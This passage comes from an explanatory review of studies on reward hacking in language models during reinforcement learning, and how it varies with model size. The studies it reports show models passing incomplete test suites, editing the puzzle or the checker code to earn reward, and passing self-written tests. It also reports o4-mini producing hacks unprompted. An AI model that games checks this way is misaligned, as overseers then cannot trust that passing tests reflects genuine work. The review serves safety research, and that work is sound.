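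At about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the result did not depend on the model family. Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models without instruction tuning all had final hack rates between 45% and 50%.

### Whether the smallest model learned to program

Beigi and colleagues report neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so we cannot tell from its low hack rate whether training helped. The model may have learned to solve more problems, or it may have kept failing.

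The hack rate is a share of all the programs a model writes, including those that fail every test. If the smallest model passed the incomplete suite with only 10% of its programs, a hack rate of 8% would mean that most of its successes were hacks, and that it was too weak either to solve the problems or to exploit the tests reliably. If it passed with 60%, most of its successes would be at least partly genuine, and a small model would have benefited from a flawed reward that led larger ones to hack.

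The small model's poor explanations fit the first case better. They suggest that it had not learned how the exploits worked, though a model this small may also be worse at answering such questions in general. Some of its 8% may not have been deliberate exploitation, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete test suite by luck.

All the models had the same training budget, so the smallest one might also have started hacking with more training. The 14-billion-parameter model trained for more than 100 steps before it hacked often. A developer who stopped training at step 100 would have seen a near-peak rate of correct solutions and might have concluded that the reward was safe.

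### How hacking developed in the 14-billion-parameter model

Beigi and colleagues asked the same three questions throughout training. They also recorded when sustained hacking first occurred, which they define as a hack rate of at least 25% for two consecutive measurements.

| Approximate step | Development |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to assess whether a program was correct |
| 47 | It began to predict whether a limited test suite would accept the program |
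| 103 | It began to explain how an incorrect program could pass |
| 164 | Sustained hacking began |

The gold pass rate peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. The proxy pass rate rose to 86%. GRPO therefore improved the model's programming at first, but later replaced much of that improvement with exploits.

This order would make sense if hacking depended on skills that small models lack. But the order of the first three stages may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since explaining how a wrong program can pass is harder than judging whether a program is correct.

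There is better evidence that these abilities contributed to hacking. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that correlated with good answers to the three questions. Removing them reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model also failed more problems outright.

In another experiment, the researchers switched the 14-billion-parameter model to the gold reward around step 180, when its hack rate was 40%. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed reward, and sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Just before the flawed reward returned, the model had a lower hack rate than the smallest model had at the end of its training,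 but it had learned the exploits and stopped using them, whereas the smallest model probably never learned them.

### A 3-billion-parameter model that hacked when a larger one did not

A smaller model can find an exploit when the prompt makes it easy to see. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The prompt contained two files, one with the puzzle and one with the code that checked the answer, and the model returned edited versions of both. Its reward depended on whether its own version of the check accepted the answer, so it could earn reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the check.

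The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO, without doing any supervised fine-tuning themselves. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. Between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, only the smaller one hacked in the general Qwen2.5 family, and only the larger one hacked in the Qwen2.5-Coder family.

The smaller hacker's method took little skill. In one example, it tried several sums, failed to reach 57, and changed the target to 175, a number it had reached. A larger model could hack less by solving more puzzles, since it would need such a trick less often.

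Khalifa and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. They used about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every one that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it could not find an answer. After this fine-tuning, several models that had not hacked before began to do so during GRPO. The table compares the two models whose methods the researchers studied most closely.

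| Model | Training | Final hack rate | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GRPO only | 61% | Changed the puzzle |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 96% | Changed the check |

Size can't explain why these two models hacked differently, because only the larger one had seen o4-mini's hacks. Those examples probably taught it to change the check, since the same model did not hack without them.

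With the same fine-tuning data, Llama and Qwen3 models of 3 and 4 billion parameters hacked less than 20% of the time, while the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models hacked far more. Size may not explain this difference, because Llama's 8-billion-parameter model also hardly hacked. The training method also differed by size, since the researchers trained all the weights of the smaller models but only added LoRA weights in the larger ones.

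Small models hacked much more when hacks made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data. When fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, 5% of them hacks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model eventually hacked about 80% of the time. Those 100 hacks were fewer than the roughly 190 in the larger dataset, so the share of hacks mattered more than the number. The small model had enough capacity to learn the exploit, and its earlier low rate came from the data.

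Removing the hacks from the original fine-tuning data also changed the result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, although the model's size and the flaw in the reward stayed the same. Its hack rate remained near zero throughout GRPO, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried.

### From 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

Hacking also spread in still smaller models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one version of the task, a model could earn full reward by passing tests it had written itself. In the other, it could earn full reward by passing the examples in the prompt, even if its program failed on everything else.

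The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. They built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to solve or hack each problem, and how each training step changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups.

The simulator's prediction of the median onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average across the eight setups, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the larger model were used to predict five others. Both methods had zero error on the one setup with a lower learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the outputs in those runs and the researchers recorded the last training step as the onset in such cases. Without that setup, the simulator's average error would be about 13%.

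The simulator has no setting for model size. Its only information about the larger model is how often that model solves or hacks each problem before training. The accurate predictions therefore suggest that hacking spread in much the same way at both sizes once training began. This fits the idea that size matters largely through its effect on the starting policy. The simulator could hardly have captured how hacking spreads if the 0.6-billion-parameter model had not hacked.

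The starting hack rate alone did not predict the onset, however, because some models that hacked more often at first took longer to reach the halfway point. Putting easy problems first brought hacking on earlier than many other orders did. Sampling more outputs for each problem could also speed up hacking, probably because it made rare exploits more likely to appear. Problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, with the same model and flawed reward.

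### Why the smallest hacker differs between experiments

Beigi and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model seldom hacked, but Deng and colleagues' smaller one evidently did. The exploits differed in how hard they were to find. Beigi and colleagues hid the tests and their weaknesses, so a model had to produce a working exploit by chance before GRPO could reinforce it. Deng and colleagues showed the model the example tests in one version of the task and, in the other, named in the prompt the test function that it could write for itself. Khalifa and colleagues showed the model the whole check. A small policy is more likely to find an exploit by chance when the prompt hints at it. The collapse of the 1B summarization policy required even less skill, since the policy earned its reward with text without spaces.

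The models also differed in their earlier training, which can greatly change hack rates even when size stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version further trained by reinforcement learning. On one benchmark for hacking with tools, DeepSeek-V3 had a hack rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%.

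Ulurmak and Kurban decline to infer a general effect of scale from the hack rates of different models, because the training, prompts, architecture and tasks also differ. They also warn against combining different kinds of exploit into a single rate. An average over the experiments here would combine stopped cars, altered puzzles and memorized examples, and its trend with model size would depend mostly on which tasks it included.

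### Training models to agree with themselves at 70 billion parameters

Size may also affect how easily later training removes reward hacking. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking. They then applied consistency training, which trains a model to give similar outputs when the prompt or sampling method changes. Most of their methods had the model generate new answers, often selected or revised those answers, and then fine-tuned the model on the results.

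With these methods, hacking fell in 58% of the runs at 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the average change over all the runs was a drop of 9 percentage points. At 70 billion parameters, it fell in none of the ten runs and rose by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, so training on their own answers reinforces the behavior instead of disrupting it.

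The 58% is close to the 50% expected if the training had no consistent effect. The results of the ten larger runs all agreed, but they came from only two closely related models, with one run per model for each of five methods. Africa and Mani also trained the 70-billion-parameter models for 20 passes through the data at a lower learning rate, but the smaller ones for only three. The extra passes could have made hacking more entrenched regardless of model size. They call the result exploratory.

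The researchers used examples to teach every model to hack, so their experiment is not evidence of which models would find exploits on their own. The larger models also did not get worse in every respect. The researchers also fine-tuned models on narrow harmful advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Consistency training reduced this broader misbehavior in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters.
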